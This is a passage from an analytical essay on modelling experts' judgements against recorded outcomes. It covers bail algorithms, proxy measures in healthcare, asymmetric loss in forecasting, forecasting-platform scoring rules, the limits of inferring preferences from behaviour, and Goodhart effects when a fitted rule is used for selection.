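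The method could be flawed because lenient judges may be unusually good at spotting risks that are not recorded in the data, and the algorithm would then get credit for their skill. To test this, the researchers trained a model on the defendants released by lenient judges and applied it to those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had special skill, the stricter judges' defendants should have missed court more often than the model predicted, but they did not.

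Letting the algorithm make every decision would also mean releasing people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers did have to guess how those people would have behaved. They assumed that they would have behaved like similar defendants who were released. If so, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by about 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail 42 per cent fewer people without more missed dates. The researchers then tried the harshest possible assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The reduction in missed dates shrank to 58 per cent of its original size, and the reduction in jailing to 44 per cent.

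### What else the judges may have wanted

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk or may care about something besides missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues call the second possibility omitted payoff bias, and they looked for it in several ways. An omitted payoff is anything the decision-maker values that the recorded outcome leaves out.

Judges may worry about new crimes, whatever the law tells them to consider. If it had released defendants at the same rate as the judges, the algorithm trained on missed court dates would also have reduced re-arrests by 11 per cent, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13 per cent. Judges may also care about racial equality. The algorithm did not use race, but Black and Hispanic defendants would have made up 90.1 per cent of the jail population, slightly more than the 88.9 per cent under the judges. When the researchers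 stopped the algorithm from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage over the judges.

The data did not include jobs or family circumstances, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia to address these factors. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the advice. This is weak evidence, because people may defer to official advice even when it doesn't serve their aims. Cowgill's recruiters similarly became more favourable to candidates once they knew the algorithm had chosen them.

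Omitted payoffs also complicate the result for the predicted judge. Suppose a judge releases a high-risk defendant because nobody else can look after her children. The judge has departed from their usual pattern for a reason that isn't in the data, so if she misses court, the decision looks like noise. The study's checks on crime and race do not rule this out. Mercy of this kind would have to be common to explain the whole result, but we cannot tell how common it was from missed court dates alone.

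Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because it leaves relatively little room for other aims. They contrast it with sentencing, where a judge also has to consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, which nobody records. An algorithm might therefore predict reoffending better than the judge without showing that the judge's sentences were wrong. They also criticise the older psychological research on experts and formulas for largely ignoring selective labels and, to a lesser degree, omitted payoffs. The Oregon admissions study is open to both criticisms, since it followed only admitted students and scored them on one overall rating.

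### Health costs and health needs

In bail, the recorded outcome was at least close to the legal goal. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described a much worse mismatch in American healthcare. The decision was which patients with complex conditions should get extra help from a care programme, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) cites this case as an example of a gap between the goal of a decision and what a model predicts.

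Care for sicker people tends to cost more. But in the United States, care for Black patients often costs considerably less than care for white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm could rank healthier white patients above sicker Black ones. Suppose, for illustration, that Black patients' care costs a fifth less than that of equally ill white patients, and that the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000. To qualify, a Black patient would have to be at least as ill as a white patient whose care costs $12,500.

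Predicting cost more accurately would not fix this problem. To find such cases, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment they take from work by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues. Developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what would still be wrong with using it. A perfect forecast of cost would still rank some sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones. The ranking would be unfair even if cost and need were highly correlated across all patients, because the errors fall mostly on one group.

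### Dawes on outcomes that nobody has measured

Dawes knew that the outcomes in his studies, such as grades and diagnoses, were short-term and "unprofound". Critics suggested that experts might do better at predicting something more important in the long run. He replied that they might, but that nobody had given a reason to expect it. The distant future is generally harder for both people and formulas to predict. Experts already predict short-term outcomes less accurately than formulas, so they could do better in the long run only if the formulas' accuracy fell much faster than their own. Dawes called the objection an "argument from a vacuum" and noted that critics had had 25 years to find a counterexample.

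This is a good reply to someone who expects experts to be better at predicting grades five years from now than grades next year. It is much less convincing for Dawes's example of an important goal, the "professional self-actualization" of graduate students, which by his account nobody could define precisely or assess until 20 years after the doctorate. Critics had been looking since 1954, when Meehl published his book. A student who started graduate school that year and took five years to finish could first have been assessed in 1979, the year Dawes's article appeared. No critic could have produced the study he asked for, so its absence is little evidence about whether experts or linear models would predict this goal better.

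His reply also assumes that the long-term outcome is a more distant version of the short-term one, but the two may differ in kind. A professor reading an application might recognise an original thinker who will earn mediocre grades, and a formula fitted to grades would give that originality no weight. The formula would be predicting the wrong thing from the start, even if its accuracy did not decline over time.

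None of this shows that experts do any better. The Oregon committee's judgements hardly predicted the faculty's later opinion of the students, and it would be odd to assume without evidence that the committee was good at predicting something harder. Anyone who thinks experts serve an unmeasured goal better should be able to name what the record leaves out and explain how experts could detect it. The interviewers who valued independence at least point to something the record may leave out, and so does a judge who considers a defendant's children.

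Dawes proposed skipping the outcome and combining cues that probably point towards the goal. For self-actualisation, he suggested test scores for intelligence, college grades for past accomplishments and letters of recommendation for what he jokingly called the "ability to snow one's colleagues". Impressing colleagues certainly helps people get good ratings and good jobs, but whether it leads to a fulfilling career is a matter of opinion, and the formula's accuracy in predicting faculty ratings cannot settle it.

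### Using expert agreement alongside outcomes

De-Arteaga and colleagues use experts' past decisions to try to recover part of the goal that the recorded outcome leaves out. They studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The call workers want to know whether a child is at risk, but the algorithms introduced to assist them predict whether the child will be removed from home. Many children at risk can be helped without being separated from their families, so an agency that followed such an algorithm too closely might overlook them.

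Guerdan and colleagues use causal diagrams to sort out the ways in which a record can mislead, and the hotline suffers from all five that they identify:

- Removal from home is an imperfect measure of risk (outcome measurement error).
- A social worker's visit may itself make the child safer, so some families look low-risk only because they received help (intervention effects).
- Nobody knows whether a child would have been removed if no one investigated the report (selective labels).
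- Past workers may have investigated some kinds of families more readily than others, so the records over-represent them (selection bias).
- What the caller said can affect the decision and be related to what happens later, but it isn't in the data (confounding).

Only the first of these arises when a decision has no effect on the outcome, as when people estimate the nutritional content of food. Guerdan and colleagues therefore separate choosing a measure of the goal from predicting that measure. Developers can test a prediction on new cases, but they can't test the measure that way because the goal isn't recorded in those cases either.

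De-Arteaga and colleagues' method learns from the experts where they agree and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. First, they train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it gives one decision a high probability, for example at least 95 per cent. Usually only one expert has seen each case, so a high probability might reflect one person's habits. To check this, they calculate how much each prediction would change if a particular expert's cases counted for slightly more, and drop from the selection any case whose prediction depends on only a few experts. For the selected cases that remain, they replace the recorded outcome with the experts' decision. Finally, they train a new model on this mix of decisions and outcomes.

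In the hotline data, call workers consistently treated some cases as high-risk that a model trained on removals did not. The new method was significantly more precise on these cases. The method can also help with selective labels. If workers always dismiss a certain kind of report, there are no outcomes to learn from, but the workers' agreement can stand in for the missing outcomes.

The method improves on recorded outcomes if, in the cases where experts agree, their decisions match the goal more often than the outcomes do. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot confirm this and that experts may agree because they share a bias. Because the method uses only near-unanimous decisions, it filters out a bias that makes a decision somewhat more likely for one group, but not a misconception that all the experts share. The corn judges agreed substantially about long ears, and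 using their agreement to correct the yield records would have made the records worse. Expert agreement deserves more trust where the experts have had feedback on the goal itself, or where the record is known to omit something they could see. The call workers meet the second condition because they hear the call.

Another partial check is to train a model on one outcome and test it on others that ought to reflect the same goal. Guerdan and colleagues call this outcome cross-validation, and Kleinberg and colleagues did it when they used violent crime to test an algorithm trained on missed court dates. The check works poorly if the other outcomes differ from the goal in the same way. For example, a model of healthcare costs might also predict hospital visits well, but patients who have trouble getting care will have both lower costs and fewer visits.

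### Asking what the decision is for

In the Denver police bullet dispute, nobody needed to infer the goal from records or past decisions. As Dawes describes it, each side had been arguing for or against particular bullets, which confused what a bullet should do with what each bullet would do. Politicians and ballistics experts were therefore making each other's judgements. Hammond and Adelman separated the two questions by asking the policymakers which effects mattered and the ballistics experts only to rate the bullets.

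The ratings showed that stopping power depended mostly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended mostly on how far the bullet penetrated. A bullet could therefore have more stopping power and do less harm, although people had argued as if more stopping power had to mean more harm. The bullet that the city adopted had more stopping power than the standard bullet, and was less likely to cause serious injury than either the standard bullet or the hollow-point bullet that the police had wanted.

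A model fitted to the preferences of either the police chief or the opponents would have ranked that side's bullet highest, without revealing that both sides could get much of what they wanted. Asking directly also makes the value judgements easier to criticise. The three effects had equal weights, but serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated in the experts' ratings, so avoiding harm in effect counted about twice as much as stopping an attacker. Some people in Denver might have disagreed with that, and they could dispute the weights because these were stated openly.

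## Forecasting: inferring what forecasters are trying to do

Some forecasters have good reasons to forecast too high or too low, and others work under rules that reward something besides accuracy. Analysts can therefore judge a model of a forecaster by the size of its errors, as Hardy and colleagues did with temperatures, only if accuracy is the forecaster's sole aim. Hammond and Adelman could ask the policymakers in Denver what they wanted from a bullet, but few people ask forecasters what they want from a forecast, because it seems obvious that they want to be right.

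### Advertising pages in *Time*

Armstrong describes a 1994 study that successfully modelled forecasters. Ashton, Ashton and Davis asked 13 experienced managers to forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell in a year. Each manager made three forecasts for each of 14 years, using sales from the first quarter, the first two quarters and the first three, for a total of 42. The researchers then fitted a model to each manager's forecasts.

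The model had smaller errors than its manager in 11 of the 13 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. On average it cut the error by 6.4 per cent, and its largest errors were 80 per cent as large as the managers'. A model fitted to the actual sales did better still.

The set-up probably favoured the models. The managers saw the years out of order and did not know which year they were looking at, so they could not allow for a recession or a long-term trend. At work they would have known the year, and a model of their judgements would have discarded the adjustments they made for it.

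Ashton and colleagues measured accuracy by the average size of the error, so a forecast 100 pages too high counted the same as one 100 pages too low. For a magazine that has to book printing capacity, one of these errors may be worse than the other.

### Three ways for a forecast to be good

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. It has consistency if it matches what the forecaster believes, quality if it matches what happens, and value if it helps someone make a better decision. Murphy's "consistency" is unrelated to the consistency that psychologists measure with Rₛ.

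Value is the closest of the three to the goal of forecasting. Murphy wrote that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value". Palmer and Richardson (2014) use this line in *Decisions, decisions…!* to introduce their argument that weather forecasts exist only to aid decisions. An analyst can check quality against a recorded outcome. Consistency is the hardest to observe because it depends on the forecaster's private belief. Brooks and Doswell (1996) compared weather forecasts with observations and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency.

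A forecast can improve in quality without becoming more valuable to its users. Suppose a fruit grower protects the orchard whenever the chance of frost is above 10 per cent. A forecaster who learns to tell a 60 per cent chance from an 80 per cent chance becomes more accurate, but the grower would protect the trees in either case. Murphy reports that a forecast with a better score on one measure of quality may even be worth less to its users.

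*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) cites a study of commercial interest-rate forecasts that did very badly on average squared error but very well at predicting whether rates would go up or down. Directional accuracy was more closely related than squared error to the profits from simple trading strategies. An analyst who looked only at squared error would have concluded that the forecasters were incompetent.

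### When the best forecast is biased

Suppose a manager thinks next week's magazine will carry 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 pages of advertising, each equally likely. The magazine books press time according to the manager's forecast. Each page it books but doesn't use costs $1,000. Each page it needs but hasn't booked costs $3,000, because an advertiser goes elsewhere.

| Forecast (pages) | Average cost of booking too many | Average cost of booking too few | Total |
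|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,000 | $36,000 | $38,000 |
| 30 | $6,000 | $18,000 | $24,000 |
| 40 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| 50 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

The manager's best forecast is 40 pages, although the average outcome is 30. Over many weeks the forecasts will exceed the outcomes by ten pages on average, which will look like a mistake to anyone who expects forecasts to be unbiased.

The general rule follows from asking when it pays to raise a forecast a little. Let *u* be the cost per unit of forecasting too low, *o* the cost per unit of forecasting too high, and *F* the probability that the outcome falls below the forecast. A small increase saves *u* if the outcome turns out higher, which has probability 1 − *F*, and costs *o* if it turns out lower, which has probability *F*. Raising the forecast therefore pays as long as *u*(1 − *F*) is greater than *oF*, and the forecaster should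 stop where

*F* = *u* / (*u* + *o*)

Statisticians call the number that satisfies this a quantile. Here *u* is 3 and *o* is 1, so the manager should choose a number with a 75 per cent chance of being high enough. Thirty pages would be enough 60 per cent of the time and 40 pages 80 per cent of the time, so 40 is the smallest choice that reaches 75 per cent. If *u* and *o* were equal, the rule would give the median, the number that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below.

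This reverses the usual ranking of the two kinds of model. A regression fitted to the manager's forecasts would keep the extra ten pages. An ordinary regression fitted to actual sales would predict the average, 30 pages. It would be more accurate by the usual measure, but following it would raise the magazine's average cost from $18,000 to $24,000. An analyst who knew the two costs could avoid that increase by fitting the sales model to the 75 per cent quantile instead, but the costs are not in the sales records.

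### Working back from forecasts to costs

If unequal costs produce a lean, perhaps the size of the lean reveals the costs. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, set out a method for doing this, which they published in its final form in 2005. They assume that the forecaster minimises a loss of the form

loss = *α* × |error| if the forecast is too low, (1 − *α*) × |error| if it is too high

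or the same with squared errors. The parameter *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.5 means that the two kinds of error cost the same. In the notation of the magazine example, *α* is *u*/(*u* + *o*). With the straight-line version, the best forecast is the one that the outcome falls below with probability *α*. In the simplest case, the estimate of *α* is therefore just the share of outcomes that fell below their forecasts.

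The 2002 draft applied the method to the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of government budget balances from 1976 to 1995. In Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the balance turned out better than the IMF had forecast for the current year in 15 or 17 of the 20 years, which gives an *α* of 0.25 or 0.15. On this reading, the IMF treated a forecast that was too optimistic as three to nearly six times as bad as one that was too pessimistic by the same amount. For Canada, *α* was 0.65, which implies that the IMF treated excess pessimism as the worse error.

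An international lender could well have such a preference, since a bigger deficit than expected causes more embarrassment than a smaller one. But the calculation is valid only if the forecasters made the best use of their information. If the IMF's economists wanted only to be accurate but were too pessimistic, the balance would also have been better than forecast in 15 years out of 20.

The method allows a partial check of that assumption. A forecaster who has a fixed *α* and uses information well should be too low equally often after a year with a large deficit and after a year with a small one. If the proportion of forecasts that are too low changes with something the forecaster already knew, no single *α* can explain the forecasts. When the researchers assumed that forecasting too high and too low were equally bad, the tests rejected rational forecasting in 36 cases across the IMF forecasts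 and a second set from the OECD. When they let *α* take any value, only seven rejections remained. Some of that drop was automatic, because a free *α* can always account for a constant bias, and with about 20 observations per country the tests could have missed many departures from rational forecasting.

*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* has the larger sample, with 108 professional forecasters of growth in American output, 90 of whom forecast too low on average. When forecasting too high and too low were treated as equally bad, nearly 30 per cent of the forecasters failed a test of rationality. When one could be worse than the other, the failure rate fell to about 5 per cent, the rate that chance alone would produce. A modest asymmetry was enough, which makes it more believable that forecasters were trying harder to avoid one kind of error.

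In the same work, however, Elliott and colleagues prove that different mixtures of poor reasoning and unequal costs produce identical results on the standard test. The two can cancel out, so that a forecaster who uses information badly passes. They also mention forecasters whose main aim is to impress clients, which is a different kind of motive from avoiding costly errors.

Later work has been less encouraging. A thesis by Grolmusz (2023) includes a joint chapter on what it calls a "serious identification problem" in the 2005 method's estimate of the asymmetry. Pierdzioch, Ruelke and Stadtmann (2012), in *Oil Price Forecasting under Asymmetric Loss*, found that oil price forecasters behaved as if forecasting too high were worse than forecasting too low. Allowing for this asymmetry did not always make the forecasts look rational, so some of the forecasters also seem to have made mistakes.

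### Rain on The Weather Channel

With weather forecasts, outsiders could find out how the forecasters worked. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected the American broadcaster's forecasts for 42 places over 14 months and compared them with hourly records of rain. When the channel gave a 20 per cent chance of rain later the same day, it rained only 5.5 per cent of the time. The channel made this forecast 4,930 times, and it was one of its two most common same-day forecasts.

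A broadcaster might exaggerate small chances of rain to keep its viewers. People blame the forecaster if they get soaked when the forecast chance of rain was low, but they hardly notice if they carry an umbrella for nothing.

A little arithmetic can test this idea. Suppose a forecaster wants to keep squared errors small but counts an error *w* times as heavily if it rains. When the true chance of rain is *p*, the best number *f* to announce is the one that minimises *wp*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*². The solution is

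*f* / (1 − *f*) = *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The announced odds are *w* times the true odds. A *w* of about 4.3 turns a true chance of 5.5 per cent into an announced 20 per cent. A forecaster with that *w* would also announce 74 per cent when the true chance was 40 per cent, but The Weather Channel's near-term forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were about right.

Bickel and Kim, who had help from a meteorologist at the company, suggest a more mundane cause. The channel's forecasters changed the verbal forecast, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than setting the probabilities themselves. A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Any probability up to 29 per cent counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all the low numbers as nearly equivalent. That would explain why the bias appeared at low probabilities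 and disappeared at higher ones.

The software explanation fits better than a general fear of angry viewers, but it is still possible that the channel worried about complaints only on days it had forecast to be dry. In either case, a regression on these forecasts would reproduce the exaggeration, and a user who mistook the exaggeration for experts' considered caution would probably be wrong.

### What forecasting contests reward

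On public forecasting platforms, people estimate the chances of events such as elections and wars, and the platform scores them afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The plain Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

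Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe a chain similar to the one from goal to fitted model. Society wants useful forecasts, a platform tries to capture usefulness with a score, and forecasters pursue the rewards tied to that score. Each step can fail. Even a perfectly accurate forecast may not serve the original goal. For example, a forecast about an Ebola outbreak changes how people respond, so the most accurate forecast may not be the one that saves the most lives.

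Their most striking example is Good Judgment Open and related platforms, which multiplied the Brier score by the share of the time a question was open during which the forecaster had taken part. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year and ends in "no". Those two weeks are the question's full duration if the event happens, because the question then closes, but only 2 weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. An early "yes" therefore has 26 times the weight of a "no", and the formula for the rain forecaster applies with a *w* of 26. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10 per cent gets the best expected score by announcing 74 per cent.

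The crowd's forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office showed roughly this pattern and were far too high at the start. Sempere and Lawsen don't think anyone was cheating on purpose. People who happened to forecast high on such questions got better scores and may have taken those scores as feedback on their skill.

Prizes distort forecasts in a different way, because aiming to finish in the top three is not the same as aiming to be accurate. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. Honest answers earned a top-three place 13.5 per cent of the time. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2 per cent, and distorting two to 17.3 per cent. Distorting a single answer helped considerably less once a contest had about ten questions.

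Some scoring rules also reward copying. Suppose two forecasters give an event 20 and 60 per cent, and a third who knows nothing about it enters their average, 40 per cent. If the event happens, the third person's Brier score is 0.36 and the other two average 0.40. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.16 and 0.20. Lower scores are better, so the copier does better than the others' average by 0.04 either way. On a platform that scores people against one another and adds up the results, copying is therefore better than leaving a question blank. One of the researchers, who was among the top 50 forecasters on the platform Metaculus, believed that someone could reach its top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median "with no thought".

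Armstrong advises analysts to model the most successful experts. These examples show a risk in that advice, because forecasters may top a leaderboard partly by knowing how to exploit the scoring rule. However, the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters were 35 to 72 per cent more accurate than any other team in the original US government tournament, and Sempere and Lawsen doubt that an advantage of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent from an improper score could explain that gap.

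### Why behaviour does not fix the aim

On the one-year question, a forecast of 74 per cent could come from an honest forecaster who believes 74 per cent or from a calculating one who believes 10 per cent. The magazine manager who says 40 pages may be weighing costs sensibly or may be too optimistic about sales. Collecting more of the same forecasts won't show which explanation is right in either case, because both explanations lead to the same forecasts.

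Stuart Armstrong (not the forecasting researcher) and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases, and an observer sees only the behaviour it produces.

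The first result is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the behaviour in question. Watching for longer can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Any such program also generates the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. They then construct three explanations that come close to this minimum:

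- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person values everything except what they do, and always picks the worst option by their own lights.

A sensible account of a person must also specify which actions were mistakes, which makes it longer than these, so a preference for short explanations favours the absurd accounts.

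Another account reverses both the aims and the planner in the sensible one. In it, the magazine manager is trying to lose as much money as possible, but is so bad at it that the magazine does well. This account is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both parts takes only a few extra symbols. Choosing the wrong account could have severe consequences. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any course of action an AI system takes, there is a reward function under which it is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

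This argument is partly informal. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore have to assume a "reasonable" language, which has no settled definition. Their result also doesn't mean that people's aims are unknowable in practice. Nobody would believe that the manager is a failed saboteur, but that is because of what we already know about managers, and the forecasts don't contain that knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann call such starting points normative assumptions. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions.

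The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by another route in an Arbital essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He supposes that an AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. Even then, he thinks, working out roughly what the person wants is a wide-open problem. To do better than the person rather than copy them, the AI needs a model of the person's mistakes. That model determines which parts of the behaviour the AI should keep and which it should correct, so it largely defines the goal.

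A linear model of an expert also contains a model of the expert's mistakes, although analysts seldom describe it that way. It treats the weighted sum as what the expert meant and everything else as error. It therefore counts a judge's mercy towards a mother as a mistake and the corn judges' preference for long ears as part of their aim.

### What can separate aims from mistakes

Since observation alone isn't enough, an analyst needs other information, and the easiest to get is what each kind of error costs. The magazine could look up the price of unused press time and ask its sales staff what a lost advertisement costs. If those costs imply that the manager should forecast the 75 per cent quantile, and the forecasts are high enough 75 per cent of the time, the manager's tendency to forecast high is probably deliberate. If they are high enough 95 per cent of the time, some of that tendency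 is probably a mistake.

Changing the conditions can also help show what a forecaster is trying to do. A manager who leans because of costs should lean less if unused press time becomes more expensive, and should hardly lean at all in a week when most of the orders are already in. If possible sales follow a bell curve, the best forecast at 3-to-1 costs is 0.67 standard deviations above the average, so halving the standard deviation should halve the lean. A manager who is simply an optimist has no reason to make these adjustments. A forecasting platform could run a similar test by putting the same question under a proper scoring rule and seeing whether the 74 per cent drops to 10.

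Another approach is to learn someone's mistakes in cases where the aim is known, then correct for them elsewhere. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah described trying to learn people's biases and goals together, because people don't behave perfectly and nobody knows their exact biases. Armstrong and Mindermann say such work assumes either that people are close to rational or that the system can first study examples with known goals. Learning from those examples also assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when the goal is unknown.

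The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test for decisions like those in the bail study. The analyst has to assume only what a judge's preferences may depend on, and does not need to know how much the judge dislikes missed court dates or jailing people. For example, if a judge's preferences do not depend on a defendant's age and the judge predicts accurately, the judge will jail people above a single level of risk, whether they are young or old.

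Suppose that 40 per cent of the young defendants whom the judge released missed court. The cut-off must be at least 40 per cent, or the judge would not have released them all. Suppose also that no more than 25 per cent of the older defendants whom the judge jailed would have missed court. Then the cut-off can be at most 25 per cent. No cut-off satisfies both conditions, so the judge must be misjudging the risk of at least one group. This holds even if the judge saw things that are not in the data, because the averages already reflect them. The analyst does need an upper limit on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court, which the records of more lenient judges can supply.

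Rambachan applied the test in New York City and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This conclusion depends on the assumption about judges' preferences. A judge who thinks that jail does special harm to the young could have a cut-off of 40 per cent for them and 25 per cent for everyone else, and would then be making no mistake. But a court could ask whether age should matter, which is much easier to argue about than a judge's whole set of values.

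### AI forecasters

Developers of AI forecasters, like employers with a screening formula, can train a system to match people's judgements, here their probabilities, or to predict actual outcomes. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tetlock and colleagues reported that the combined forecasts of several language models rivalled a human crowd's in accuracy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why such comparisons are easy to get wrong. A model tested on past events may have been trained on text that reports the results. A model that can look up the crowd's current forecast can also score well by repeating it, as human copiers do.

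A system trained to match the crowd on Good Judgment Open would have learned to start too high on questions that might close early. Training on results with a proper score removes that incentive, but the choice of training questions can bring the same error back. Of 100 questions like the one with a 10 per cent chance of an early "yes", about ten will have closed after a month, all with a "yes", and the other 90 will still be open. A developer who trains on all the questions closed so far will teach the system that such events nearly always happen. This is another case of selective labels, and the remedy is to leave out any question whose final deadline has not passed, even if its answer is already known.

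Training on results also changes whose aims the forecast serves. A model that copies the magazine manager would forecast 40 pages for everyone, including a rival magazine for which unused press time is the more expensive error. A model trained on results can instead give the probability of each possible number of pages, which lets each magazine choose its own forecast. The first magazine can use the 75 per cent quantile and the rival a lower one, but each has to know its own costs.

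## What happens when decisions are made by the fitted rule

Most of the correlations in studies of experts and formulas come from cases where the formula was not used to make decisions. Researchers fitted a rule to past judgements, then compared both the rule and the judgements with what had happened. An organisation that adopts the rule gives jobs, loans or hospital beds to the people who score highest, and they are not a representative sample of the people in the old records. A correlation measured across everyone in those records may therefore be a poor guide to how well the rule predicts outcomes among the people it selects.

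Garrabrant first listed four mechanisms that can weaken the link between a proxy and a goal in this situation, and Manheim and Garrabrant later set them out more formally. For a model of an expert, they work as follows:

- **Regressional:** a high score is partly merit and partly error, so choosing the top scorers also means choosing large errors in their favour.
- **Extremal:** the top scorers may be unlike any case the expert judged, and the fitted weights may not hold for them.
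- **Causal:** the organisation changes a cue directly, without changing whatever the cue used to indicate.
- **Adversarial:** people who want a good score change their cues to get one.

### The best of a thousand

Suppose that a rule's scores correlate at ρ with the goal, and that scores and goal values jointly follow bell curves. A candidate whose score is *s* standard deviations above average then has an expected goal value of ρ*s*. The top scorer among *n* candidates has an expected goal value of

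ρ × E[max of *n*]

where E[max of *n*] is the average value of the highest of *n* draws from a bell curve:

E[max of *n*] = ∫ *x* · *n* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other *n* − 1 draws all fall below *x*. The factor *n* is there because any of the draws could be the highest.

The table applies this to the average model of Goldberg's clinicians (ρ = 0.31) and to his outcome model (ρ = 0.46), with the recorded outcome as the goal. All figures are in standard deviations above the average candidate.

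| Candidates | Score of the top scorer | Goal value, ρ = 0.31 | Goal value, ρ = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

Anyone who took the scores at face value would be disappointed. The top scorer among 1,000 candidates looks exceptional, but on average is only one standard deviation above the mean on the goal, with roughly a 15 per cent chance of being below it. The weak rule still does better than drawing a candidate at random, which gives an expected goal value of zero, and its advantage grows with the pool. The organisation should still choose the top scorer, but multiply the score by ρ to predict how well that candidate will do.

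Better weights help more than a bigger applicant pool here. An employer with 100 applicants and the 0.46 rule can expect a better hire than one with 1,000 applicants and the 0.31 rule.

Selection also lowers the correlation among the people selected, because their scores are all high and differ little. With bell curves, a correlation of 0.31 in the whole pool falls to 0.13 among the top tenth and 0.10 among the top hundredth. An employer who checked the rule on 100 of its own hires could not tell 0.13 from zero, and might scrap a rule that had chosen those hires well. (Selection also tends to make the cues negatively correlated, so the exact weights matter more among the finalists than they did in the pool.)

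### Rare but enormous errors

Stricter selection can make the result worse if the score's errors do not follow a bell curve. Suppose a score measures the goal perfectly, except that a clerical slip adds ten standard deviations to one score in every 1,000. The score still correlates at 0.95 with the goal. The table compares this score with one that has the same correlation but bell-curve errors.

| Candidates | Goal value of the top scorer, bell-curve errors | Goal value of the top scorer, rare slips |
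|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.39 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 1.37 |

The correlation of 0.95 does not show how the number of candidates affects the result. There is usually no slip among 100 candidates, so the top scorer is the best, but among 1,000 there is probably at least one, and whoever benefits from it will almost certainly come first.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out in general how stricter selection on a measure affects the goal. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, and assume at first that the goal and the error are unrelated. The effect depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer.

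When the errors and the goal both follow a bell curve, the goal keeps improving as the bar rises, as in Goldberg's case. When the goal can only lie between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential curve, the goal improves for a while and then stays level. If an exponential error exceeds a given level, the expected excess is the same whatever that level is. Once the bar is so high that every candidate needs a sizeable error to clear it, raising it further does nothing to separate good candidates from bad ones.

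Power-law errors have a thicker tail, so very large ones are less rare, and the larger the error needed to pass a cutoff, the further it tends to overshoot. If a good and a poor candidate both pass a very high cutoff, the poor one needed a larger error and so tends to have the higher score. Within this top group, the measure and the goal are therefore negatively correlated. As selection tightens, the average goal value of those selected rises, peaks and then falls back towards the average of the whole pool.

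For this case El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how small a fraction to select, √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. A correlation of 0.9 would justify choosing only about the top half, and 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Choosing the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply to every proxy. The limit assumes a measure that tracks the goal closely, so it gives no usable answer for a rule with a validity of 0.31. In another of their examples, where the goal and the error both had power-law tails but the goal's was thinner, the decline began only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure gets better at the extremes.

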